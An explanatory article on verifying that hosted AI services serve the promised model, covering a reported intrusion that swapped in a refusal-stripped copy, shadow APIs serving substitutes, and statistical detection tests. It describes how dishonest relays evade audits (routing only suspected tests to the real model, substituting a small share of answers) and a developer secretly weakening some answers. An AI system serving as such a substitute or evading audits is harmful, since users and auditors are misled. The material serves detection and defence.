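# Can users verify that the model answering them is the model they were promised?

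## What exactly is promised, and who could break the promise?

A hosted AI model runs on computers that its users don't own. A user types a prompt into an app, or a program sends one through an API (an interface by which one program calls another), and receives some text and the name of a model. Verifying the model means checking that the named model produced the text. Up to three businesses may be involved. A developer trains the model, a provider runs it, and a relay resells access to it, though one company can fill more than one of these roles. Model substitution occurs when any of them serves a different model, or an altered copy, under the promised name without telling users. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that substitution is hard to detect because users see only the answers and perhaps a little metadata, while only the provider sees the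 machines. There is also a financial motive, since large models are so expensive to run that substituting a cheaper one saves money.

### One request, there and back

Suppose the maker of a tax-help app advertises that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gives the answers, and someone asks the app whether the cost of a bicycle is deductible. The model, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, consists of weights, which are numbers produced by training that determine how it responds. DeepSeek (2026) reports that it has 552 billion of them. The weights are open, so anyone may download and run them.

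The app turns the user's question into a request that also contains the name of the wanted model, some settings and usually a system prompt (standing instructions that the app's maker wrote and the user does not see). The app may send this request straight to a provider, but many apps use a relay, which offers many models through one address and one bill. The app's encryption protects the request only until it reaches the relay. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the relay then opens a separate encrypted connection to the provider, and that between the two connections it holds both the prompt and the reply as readable text.

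The relay also chooses which company will answer. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes how its relay weighs each provider's price, speed and reliability, picks one partly at random, and tries another if the request fails. The same question asked in two separate conversations may therefore go to two different companies.

The provider's serving software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chips combine them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. In an example from OpenAI's API reference, the model is replying to "Hello!" and gives the opening token "Hello" a log probability of −0.317 (about 73%) and "Hi"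 a log probability of −1.319 (about 27%), so two users who get different greetings may well have the same model.

Settings shift these odds without changing the model's weights. The best known is temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which would raise "Hello" from 73% to about 88%.

The finished text travels back through the provider, relay and app, along with a field for the model's name. In OpenAI's reference, this field is a plain string. Another field, a fingerprint of the backend configuration, was meant to help users notice changes on the server, but OpenAI now marks it as deprecated. With vLLM, a program that many providers use to serve open-weight models, the operator chooses the name. Red Hat's *vLLM server usage* lists separate options for the weights to load and the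 name to put in the reply, and the two need not match. An operator can use this honestly, for example to give a long file path a short public name, but the name is still a claim by whoever sends the reply. A relay can overwrite it, and Xie and colleagues note that the client cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute.

Providers sometimes openly serve different weights under the same name. When DeepSeek retired its V4-Flash model in September 2026, it announced that requests for the old name would temporarily go to V4.1-Flash. It announced the same for the larger V4-Pro but changed that plan before the deadline, as Yotta Labs (2026) reported. A program that kept requesting V4-Flash got new weights, and its users would have known only if somebody had read the notice.

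### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A promise about a model can refer to a cryptographic hash, which identifies the model more reliably than a name does. A hash is a short value computed from a file. A toy hash for a model with four weights, 12, 7, 30 and 5, could multiply the first by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and the fourth by 4, add the results and keep the last two digits. The sum is 136, so the hash is 36. Changing the 7 to an 8 raises the sum to 138 and the hash to 38, so anyone who knows the right hash can detect the change. The toy hash is easy to cheat, since the weights 14, 6, 30 and 5 also give 36. Secure hash functions produce much longer hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.

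A digital signature shows who made a statement. The signer computes it from the message with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If a provider signed its replies, a relay could no longer alter them unnoticed. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that the provider sign only a fixed core of each reply, because honest relays reformat messages, which would invalidate a signature over the full message. But a provider could still sign a false model name, because a signature guarantees only where a statement came from.

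A commitment is a published value that binds its author to one set of weights without revealing them. A developer could make one by hashing the weights together with a secret random number, which prevents outsiders from testing guesses against the published hash. If the developer later has to show an inspector the weights, it cannot pass off different ones as the originals. Neither a hash nor a commitment alone shows which weights a remote chip is using when it answers.

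### What the user thinks they were promised

"You are talking to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash" can mean several things, depending partly on the precision of the model's weights. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, using fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values; if these are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.5431 becomes 0.5. DeepSeek labels the V4.1-Flash weights as 8-bit on its download page. At one byte per weight, they take up roughly 552 gigabytes. A 4-bit copy would need about half as much memory, and so fewer chips. OpenRouter warns that quantized models may do worse on some prompts, and it lets customers filter providers by precision, although one of the listed levels is "unknown".

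The table separates the promises by showing, for the tax app, how each can fail while others hold.

| Promise | A way to break it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| These exact weights | The provider loads a copy that somebody has trained further | Precision, instructions and settings |
| This precision | The provider rounds the 8-bit weights to 4 bits | Instructions and settings |
| These instructions and settings | The relay adds a line to the system prompt that favours one brand of tax software | Exact weights and precision |
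| The model that passed the safety tests | The developer tested the model together with a content filter, and the provider leaves the filter out | Exact weights, precision, instructions and settings |
| No hidden behaviour | Training has left a backdoor, which stays silent until a secret trigger appears in the prompt | All of the above |

In the case of the relay that favours one brand, the provider's file may be identical to DeepSeek's published file, and a hash would confirm it, but the user still gets advice that somebody has paid for. A matching hash, together with proof that the provider runs that file, would verify the promises about weights and precision but not the other three.

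Which promise matters depends on the user. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on researchers who publish results under a model's name. It defines "model provenance integrity" as an intact link between the advertised model and the backend that answers. If the link breaks, a safety study may describe a model that the researchers never meant to test. A company whose product relies on the model to refuse dangerous requests cares most about getting the version that was safety-tested. Cai and colleagues warn that even quantization or further training without bad intent might affect safety.

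### Who could break them

The most common motive is probably money. A relay that charges for an expensive model and passes requests to a cheap one keeps the difference. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume that the relay can also read every prompt, override instructions and settings, insert hidden prompts and rewrite replies. They assume it can spot requests that look like a test and send only those to the real model. According to Xie and colleagues, if the user's software acts on the replies, as coding assistants do when they run commands, a malicious relay could gain control of the user's machine or copy passwords from the traffic.

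Relays differ widely in how much they disclose. Zhang and colleagues use the term "shadow APIs" for services that resell access with their own credentials, get around the official provider's regional restrictions and do not document where requests go. Demand for them comes from high prices, payment barriers and the lack of direct access to OpenAI's API in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The definition excludes platforms such as OpenRouter, which disclose their routing.

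A provider can save on chips and memory by substituting another model for the one it promised. Cai and colleagues list the likely substitutes: a smaller model of the same family, a quantized copy, a further-trained variant, or a model from another family. They add that a provider may also reroute requests merely because the promised model is overloaded. This still breaks the promise to the user, but the provider has less reason to hide it.

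An intruder can change whatever the compromised system controls. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that an intruder replaced the weights behind one of the provider's endpoints that month with a copy that hardly ever refused. Intruders can also get in through software that others install, as in the compromise of the relay package LiteLLM. They might want free use of an unrestricted model, other people's data, or influence over other people's answers. An insider at a relay or provider could do the same without breaking in, for a bribe, out of a grudge or on behalf of someone else, and could deceive their employer as well as the customers.

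The developer is in a different position because it makes the model that everyone else promises to serve. It could train a preference or a backdoor into the model, or release different weights from the ones it tested. It might do so to promote its own products, keep some control over copies that others run, or rush a release. If the weights are secret and the developer is the only provider, there is no outside copy to compare against.

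When verification relies on hardware, users also have to trust the chip maker. Some processors can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program they have loaded, and the signature traces back to the chip maker. Xie and colleagues have to assume that this root of trust is sound. Whoever controls the signing keys could sign attestations for software that never ran. A chip maker that did this would risk its business for little direct profit, so false attestations seem more likely to result from stolen keys or government pressure.

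A state could use any of these routes, by legal order or by intrusion. It might want to read prompts, censor certain subjects, or slip flaws into code that the model writes for a rival's programmers. It could also limit the change to a handful of people, so that tests from other accounts would not detect it.

### The problem stated formally

Cai and colleagues turn the user's question into a statistical one. Let x be a prompt and y a possible answer. The promised model gives each answer a probability, P_spec(y | x), and the service that actually responds gives it a probability P_actual(y | x). The auditor has to decide between two hypotheses:

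H₀ (honest provider): P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x

H₁ (substitution): P_actual(y | x) ≠ P_spec(y | x) for some prompt x

"Every prompt" means every prompt from the range that the user cares about, which Cai and colleagues write as a distribution π(x). The comparison is between probabilities because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the promised model opens with "Hello" 73% of the time and the service does so 33% of the time, a modest number of repeated requests will reveal the difference. A provider can make the difference harder to detect by sending only some requests to the substitute. If one request in ten goes to the substitute and the rest go to the promised model, "Hello" appears 69% of the time, and the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 4. *API-TAIL* (2026), a proposal for auditing such mixtures from text alone, notes that no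 single response reveals them.

One prompt on which the probabilities clearly differ is enough to reject H₀, but no finite set of prompts can establish it, because they may differ on a prompt that nobody tried. Miao and colleagues therefore limit their H₀ to a fixed list of audit requests, each with specified settings.

H₀ is also a statement about behaviour, which depends on more than weights, so a provider with the right weights and an undisclosed system prompt violates it. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that providers' system prompts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers for substitution. Miao and colleagues concede that their test cannot by itself tell a swapped model from an added tool or a hidden instruction. A copy whose weights differ in ways that never affect an answer satisfies H₀ but breaks the promise of exact weights.

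Finally, the auditor needs P_spec to compare against. With open weights, the auditor can run the model locally, given enough hardware. With secret weights, the usual reference is the developer's own service, so the comparison can expose a dishonest relay but not a dishonest developer. A backdoor that the developer trained into the promised weights is part of P_spec, so a provider that serves those weights faithfully satisfies H₀.

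## Has a different model been served without users knowing?

Yes, and the best-documented case happened in November 2026 at Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and runs open-weight models for customers. In two studies of other services, auditors flagged 22 endpoints (addresses where programs send requests to a model) whose answers did not fit the promised model, but they could seldom establish the cause.

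### An intruder's copy at Prime Intellect

At 01:24 UTC on 8 November, an intruder replaced a deployment behind Prime Intellect's endpoint for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The replacement stayed in place until 06:35 UTC on 10 November, a little over 53 hours. According to Prime Intellect's 19 November advisory, an "abliterated" copy of the model, meaning one modified to reduce or remove refusals, answered the requests that reached this deployment. Abliterated weights for V4.1-Flash were already public, so the intruder did not have to make them.

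The intruder did not change the tokenizer, the serving configuration or the chat template (which arranges a conversation in the format the model expects). The model name in a reply normally comes from the serving configuration, so customers presumably still saw the name they had asked for.

Prime Intellect later tested the replacement. The replacement's scores had not changed on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, or on τ-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools while talking to a customer. But its refusals had almost disappeared on three collections of harmful requests.

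| Benchmark | Harmful prompts | Refused by the original | Refused by the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

A customer who monitored only the quality of the answers would have missed the swap, but a test of refusals would have exposed it quickly. At these rates, the original would refuse all or nearly all of ten JailbreakBench prompts, and the replacement would most likely refuse none. A single harmful answer would have been weak evidence of a swap, since the original failed to refuse 42 of the HarmBench prompts. Testing both quality and refusals would still guard only against changes of this kind. A copy trained to recommend one brand of tax software, for example, could pass both tests.

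The damage depended on what customers used the model for. An app that summarises invoices was probably unharmed, but one that relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests lacked that protection for two days. Prime Intellect contacted all affected customers and advised those who depended on refusals to review their outputs from the period. It could not review the outputs itself because its endpoints do not log requests. The company examined the disks and memory of every machine involved and found no evidence that the intruder had recorded prompts or replies or reached any other model. Its investigation was ongoing when it published the advisory.

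### What auditors have found from outside

Prime Intellect could inspect its own machines, but outside auditors can examine only the answers, which they usually compare statistically with answers from a trusted copy of the model.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) examined 31 endpoints at nine providers in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published, so the researchers could run the originals themselves. They asked every endpoint to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia, and for the two smaller models they added programming tasks and general instructions. They collected about ten answers per prompt, and each test cost less than a dollar. Because many providers routinely use 16-bit weights, the researchers flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit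 copy.

They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, or 35%. Four belonged to Perplexity, three to Amazon Bedrock, two to Groq, and one each to Fireworks and Replicate. Together passed every test despite having disclosed that it quantized models, which suggests that the test can miss mild quantization. Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses, and it states that no provider saw the results before publication. The models and many of the services have changed since then, so the 35% is a historical figure.

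The shadow APIs described earlier, which resell access without documenting where requests go, did worse. Zhang and colleagues found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers. Among papers from two large 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that called language models through an API, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three popular services, using a fingerprinting program that compared the answers with those of known models and identified the closest match. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the promised model.

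The 11 mismatches are of very different kinds. Zhang and colleagues call the three services A, E and H.

| Promised model | Closest match | Service | How the match differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E | Much smaller open-weight model from another developer |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H | Small open-weight model from another developer |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H | Small open-weight model from another developer |
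| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H | Same developer, but without extended reasoning |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A | Another version from the same developer |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A, E | Newer version |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A | Larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H | Larger model |

The six endpoints in the first four rows fit the obvious motive of selling a cheap model under an expensive name. Service A charged the full official price for its GPT-5. The last two rows don't fit that motive, because a relay gains nothing by giving customers a larger model than they paid for. In those rows, the fingerprinting program may have misidentified closely related models. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones in 3% of cases and missed substitutes in 5%, but the test included only three honest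 endpoints.

In the most striking mismatch, two endpoints that were supposed to serve GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B. They did behave differently from the official service, but it is doubtful that the substitute was GLM-4-9B. The endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition-level mathematics test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the promised model on standard benchmarks, but a model with 9 billion weights is unlikely to come that close to GPT-5 on this test. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 3% when they ran it on the same test. Either a stronger model than GLM-4-9B was answering, or the relay had altered GPT-5's answers enough to make the program misidentify the model.

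Across the 24 endpoints, a service's price relative to the official price did not predict how much accuracy its customers lost.

### Fraud, quantization or a faulty setup

Fraud requires that someone knew the model was wrong and hid it, which answers alone cannot establish. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint sold under one name matches another model, and they state that the term does not imply intent. For instance, the relay's operator may have bought access from a supplier who cheated.

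Quantization is harder to classify because it depends on what the host promised. A host that advertises a 4-bit copy and serves one deceives nobody, but a host deceives its customers if it secretly rounds the weights further than it promised, even if the answers change so little that they never notice. Gao and colleagues name quantization as one possible cause of the differences they found, along with deliberate watermarks in the text and wrongly implemented settings, but their test does not distinguish between these causes. Answers from Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. But Perplexity's answers were also less varied than the original's, and a lower temperature alone can have that effect.

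In one case, the same shadow APIs probably served the right model with the wrong settings. At all three services, the model sold as Gemini-2.5-flash matched the fingerprint of the real one, but its accuracy on a test of medical knowledge was about 37%, compared with 84% at Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services used the real model but reduced or turned off its reasoning to save money. Accuracy fell by almost exactly the same amount at all three, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier.

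The clearest evidence for faulty setups comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models. Users had complained that Kimi K2 handled tool calls unreliably. In a tool call, the model sends the user's software a request to run a function, such as a web search, and the request must be in an exact format. Moonshot AI publishes a comparison of hosts called *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The company sends 4,000 requests to each host and to its own service, then measures whether the host's copy calls tools in the same cases as Moonshot AI's copy and how many of those calls have the right format.

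Because the model's output is partly random, even Moonshot's own service gives results that vary between runs. Repeated runs of the K2 Thinking model scored about 76% on the first measure, and Moonshot accepts anything above 73%. In the results of 15 November 2025, two of the 11 outside hosts scored below that limit, NovitaAI with 72% and Chutes with 68%. For another version, K2-0905, the limit was 80%, and two of 12 hosts missed it, Groq with 70% and Nebius with 51%.

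For K2-0905, four hosts (Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud and Together) formatted only 72% to 73% of tool calls correctly, compared with 100% on Moonshot's own service. When Moonshot ran the model on two standard programs, it scored 76% on vLLM and 73% on SGLang. The four hosts therefore did about as well as anyone would by loading the published weights into standard software. Moonshot advises hosts to add a step that forces the output into the required format. Its own service also corrects the labels of earlier tool calls before passing them to the model, which a host might not know to do.

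vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes the same problem in an engineer's attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results. He had no customers, and so no reason to cheat, but his first setup of Kimi K2 performed far worse than Moonshot's service because it was misconfigured.

By April 2026, Moonshot had found that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users reported. Its own service now enforces the intended temperature in thinking mode, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. After testing various hosts, Moonshot concluded that differences from its official service were widespread. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) recommends the official service alongside the comparison. However, the company has published the testing program and half of the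 requests, so a host that disputes its score can repeat much of the test.

Developers make such mistakes on their own services too. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, published on 17 September 2025, Anthropic traced the problem to three separate faults in the systems that served the models. According to The Decoder, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

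The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. It worsened from 29 August and affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to post-mortem figures in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's running incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), says that the fault ended on 4 September and that detailed reports from users helped identify the bugs.

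Many users had suspected that Anthropic was saving money at busy times. The company denied this, writing that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders could not check the denial. To a user, a fault that affects one request in six looks much like a provider sending one request in six to a cheaper model.

Product changes can cause similar confusion. For six weeks in March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code complained about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company traced the complaints to three overlapping product changes, each affecting a different share of users, and that the model's weights had stayed the same.

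### Changes that were announced

Some companies replace models openly. DeepSeek (2026) announced that it would reroute V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from 14 September, arguing that outside tests had put V4.1-Flash ahead on performance, cost and speed. It later dropped the plan and kept V4-Pro running on the old terms, citing user demand. Customers who had built products around V4-Pro had evidently objected, which they could do only because they knew in advance. Riley (2026) reported in *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster* that DeepSeek updated the model in October, so the V4.1-Flash name, like the retired V4-Flash name, has covered more than one release.

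Anthropic sometimes switches models for a single request to Claude Fable 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request, and if one detects a dangerous subject, a less capable model answers instead. At first that model was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to notify the user each time. By August 2026, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's post on those safeguards. Programs that use the API can request an automatic switch to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic then labels the reply to show the switch. Otherwise they receive a refusal that names the classifier responsible.

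Anthropic tells users to expect these switches often, even in routine cybersecurity work, and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. A biologist who pays for Fable 5 may therefore get many answers from an Opus model, but will know which ones.

One safeguard originally gave users no such notice. When a request related to developing frontier language models, the most capable kind, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less effective. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had described this in the system card, the technical document that accompanied the model, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users could therefore read about the policy, but they could not tell whether it had weakened a particular answer. An auditor who sent a thousand typical requests would probably not have triggered the safeguard.

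After criticism from researchers and developers, Anthropic apologised on 11 June and announced that these requests, too, would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, according to WinBuzzer (2026). A secretly weakened answer would have misled a researcher measuring what Fable 5 could do just as much as a substitute model would have, although no model was substituted in this case.

### Cases that nobody counts

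None of these figures measures an ordinary user's chance of getting the wrong model. Gao and colleagues chose well-known companies that served Llama. Zhang and colleagues chose shadow APIs that were popular with researchers and offered every model they wanted to test, and they explicitly do not generalize their results to the other 14 services they had identified. Moonshot tests hosts of its own models. These choices could make the rates too high or too low for services in general. Services that hide their suppliers probably serve the wrong model more often than average, but popular services may have more to lose from being caught than small relays that nobody has audited.

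All these audits cover limited periods, so they could easily miss a replacement that lasted 53 hours, like the one at Prime Intellect. Four of the 17 shadow APIs had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper, so nobody can audit them any more.

Incidents are also more likely to become public when companies discover them and are willing to admit them. Prime Intellect was the victim of an intruder and had customers to warn, whereas a provider that swaps models to save money has a strong reason not to disclose it. Prime Intellect's advisory does not explain how the company noticed the replacement, so outsiders can't judge whether a more careful intruder would have escaped detection. The advisory is also easy to miss because the company has set the page not to appear in search engines.

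Finally, a dishonest service can prepare for an audit. Half of Moonshot's test requests are public, and a host could tune its setup to them. Miao and colleagues assume that a relay can use the real model only for requests it suspects are tests. If a relay does this, auditors may measure far less substitution than paying customers experience.

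## Can the answers themselves reveal a substitution?

Answers can usually reveal a substitution if a clearly different model handles every request. A few hundred cheap questions are then enough to detect it. Detection is much harder if the substitute is a quantized copy of the promised model or handles only some of the requests. All the tests in this section work without the provider's cooperation.

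### Asking the model its name

Asking a model which model it is, the most obvious test, is unreliable because the model cannot inspect the file that the server has loaded. It generates a name as it does any other text, from its training and the system prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Cai and colleagues that this question fails to reveal a change in a model's size, version or quantization. A system prompt can also contain an instruction to give a different name. The altered copy at Prime Intellect would probably have given the right name, since the intruder had changed little apart from its refusals.

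A text classifier, a program trained on many sample answers to predict which model wrote a new one, does better. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites one that picked the right model out of five 97% of the time. But Zhu and colleagues report that when Cai and colleagues tried the same method on quantized copies, it failed to identify them. Quantization changes a single answer too little for a classifier to detect. It may still change how often the model gives each answer, which an auditor can measure by collecting many answers.

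### Comparing two sets of answers

Model equality testing, the method behind the audit of 31 Llama endpoints, looks for such changes in frequency. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the promised model, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and calculates how far apart the two sets are. Gao and colleagues use a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

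MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

P is the distribution of the trusted copy's answers, and y and y′ are two answers drawn from it. Q is the distribution of the service's answers, and z and z′ are two answers drawn from it. E is the average over many such draws, and the kernel k measures how similar two answers are. The formula adds the average similarity within each set of answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

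The Hamming kernel, the most effective of those Gao and colleagues tried, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the trusted copy answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the service answers "a cat sat" and "a dog sat". The trusted copy's two answers match at two positions, and so do the service's. Pairing each of the trusted copy's answers with each of the service's gives 2, 1, 1 and 0 matches, an average of 1. The discrepancy is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

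The auditor can use a permutation test to check whether a discrepancy of 2 is large. The auditor mixes the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets, recalculates the discrepancy, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of splits that give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The real split gives 2 and the other two both give −1, so the p-value is one in three. Auditors commonly require a p-value below 5%, which four answers cannot reach, however different they look. An auditor who can query the trusted copy freely can also compare sets of its answers with each other many times to see how large the discrepancy gets by chance. Gao and colleagues did this in their main simulations.

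The power of such a test is the probability that it flags a service that really does differ. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the median power was 77.4% against a range of quantized and watermarked copies, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test had much less power against 16-bit copies of full-precision weights. It detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

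Those results come from comparing tokens, but many services return only plain text. The auditor then has to compare characters, which makes quantization and watermarks harder to detect. The test still caught every pair of different models in every trial, except for some pairs within the Llama family. It distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time, and a provider might serve the smaller model in place of the larger one to save money. Two independent audits, each using fresh answers, would both miss this swap only about 6% of the time.

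Cai and colleagues were less impressed by statistical tests on text. They found that such tests need many requests and still miss subtle substitutions.

### When only some answers come from the substitute

The effect of mixing follows from the formula. The MMD is the square of the distance between two averages, one for each set of answers. If a share q of the service's answers comes from a substitute S, the service's average moves only a fraction q of the way from the promised model to the substitute, so

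MMD(P, mixture) = q² × MMD(P, S)

If the provider substitutes one answer in five, q² is 1/25, and the discrepancy falls 25-fold. When the two distributions are this close, the random error in the auditor's estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers. The auditor therefore needs about 25 times as many answers to detect the mixture as reliably as a full swap, or 6,250 where 250 would have been enough. The most expensive audit by Gao and colleagues cost $0.93, so one 25 times as large would cost about $23. A company could easily pay that for a single audit, but few users would pay it every day.

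Without the additional answers, the test is likely to miss the mixture. Zhu and colleagues credit Cai and colleagues with showing that providers can evade detection by substituting answers at random.

Mixing also reduces the provider's savings, because substituting one answer in five saves only a fifth as much as substituting all of them. At one in twenty, the auditor needs 400 times as many answers as for full substitution, but the provider saves only a twentieth as much. This should discourage providers motivated by money, but it would not discourage an intruder who wants to alter a few answers on a particular subject.

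### One answer per question

Ordinary users rarely ask the same question ten times in a row. Zhu and colleagues propose a test that sends each question to the service only once. They take 100 prompts from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The service answers each prompt once, and a trusted copy of the model on the auditor's own machine answers it 100 times.

The auditor then scores each answer by how probable its tokens are according to the trusted copy. At each position, the auditor ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable and takes the natural logarithm of the rank of the token that appeared. The score is the average of these logarithms. An answer whose four tokens ranked 1, 1, 4 and 2 would score (0 + 0 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 4 = 0.52, and an answer made up entirely of the most probable tokens would score 0.

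Next, the auditor compares the service's score with the 100 local scores for the same prompt. If it is higher than 83 of them, the service's answer has a rank of 0.83. When the service runs the promised model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. Over 100 prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quantized copy that chooses improbable tokens slightly too often will produce too many high ranks. The auditor can use a standard test, Cramér–von Mises, to turn the unevenness into a p-value.

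Zhu and colleagues limited their test and the MMD test to 100 service requests each. They varied the share of substituted answers from none to all and averaged each test's power over that range. No test can average 1, because none can reliably detect a share close to zero.

| What the provider serves | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
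| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden prompt that disables refusals | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Both tests detected the hidden prompts reliably. Neither could detect the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, which they flagged about as often as they flagged the genuine models. An 8-bit copy takes up half the memory of a 16-bit one, so a provider could save a lot of money by substituting it, with little risk of being caught by either test. Customers might lose little, since their answers would hardly change, but they would not be getting the precision they paid for.

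The rank-based test is less sensitive than the MMD test to trivial formatting differences. One live service, run by Hugging Face, left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one position, so the MMD test, which compares answers position by position, flagged the service in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service in only 21% of trials. The rank-based test flagged it in 19% of trials even with the space missing.

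Running the trusted copy is the main expense of the rank-based test. The auditor sends the service only 100 requests, which cost little, but needs 10,000 answers from the trusted copy, along with its token probabilities. One graphics card was enough for the small models that Zhu and colleagues tested. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the auditor would need machines with more than 552 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone.

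### Random numbers and favourite colours

When asked for a random number, language models give answers that are far from random. Bruckner asked many models for a random number between 1 and 100, 30 times each. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o varied among 42, 37 and 57. The frequencies of such answers form a fingerprint of the model, which requires only one output token per request.

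The full fingerprint uses ten tasks, including a coin flip, a random city and a favourite colour, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 combinations. To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each combination and takes the average. The divergence is 0 if two models give the same answers at the same rates and 1 if they have no answers in common. If one model always says 42 and another says 42 half the time and 37 the other half, the divergence is about 0.31.

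Bruckner collected 326,047 answers from 165 models on OpenRouter for $34.44. To measure errors, he split each model's answers in half and checked whether the halves matched each other better than they matched other models. He reports the equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors.

| Combinations used | Requests per audit | Equal error rate |
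|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | about 120 | 10.6% |
| 40 | about 600 | 7.3% |

An error rate of 7.3% is good for a test that costs a few cents at most, but too high for a positive result to prove a substitution. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the test would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 of the other 950, so most of the flagged endpoints would be serving the right model. The test is more useful for deciding which endpoints to examine more closely.

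Real audits are also harder than matching two halves of one collection, because the reference often comes from another provider with different machines and software. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers, 0.227 between two providers of the same model, and 0.463 between different models. Bruckner calculated that a genuine endpoint has a 97% chance of matching its reference more closely than an impostor does when the reference is the other half of the same collection, and an 88% chance when it comes from another provider.

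Fingerprints let an auditor compare a service with models that nobody suspected. Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the model's fingerprint was 0.141 away from that of an open-weight Qwen3 model, about the same distance as between fingerprints from two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation of fraud. Fingerprints don't always reveal which model another was built from, though. A model that Nvidia developed from Llama 3.3 had a fingerprint closer to those of Qwen models than to that of any Llama model, probably because Nvidia had trained it so much further.

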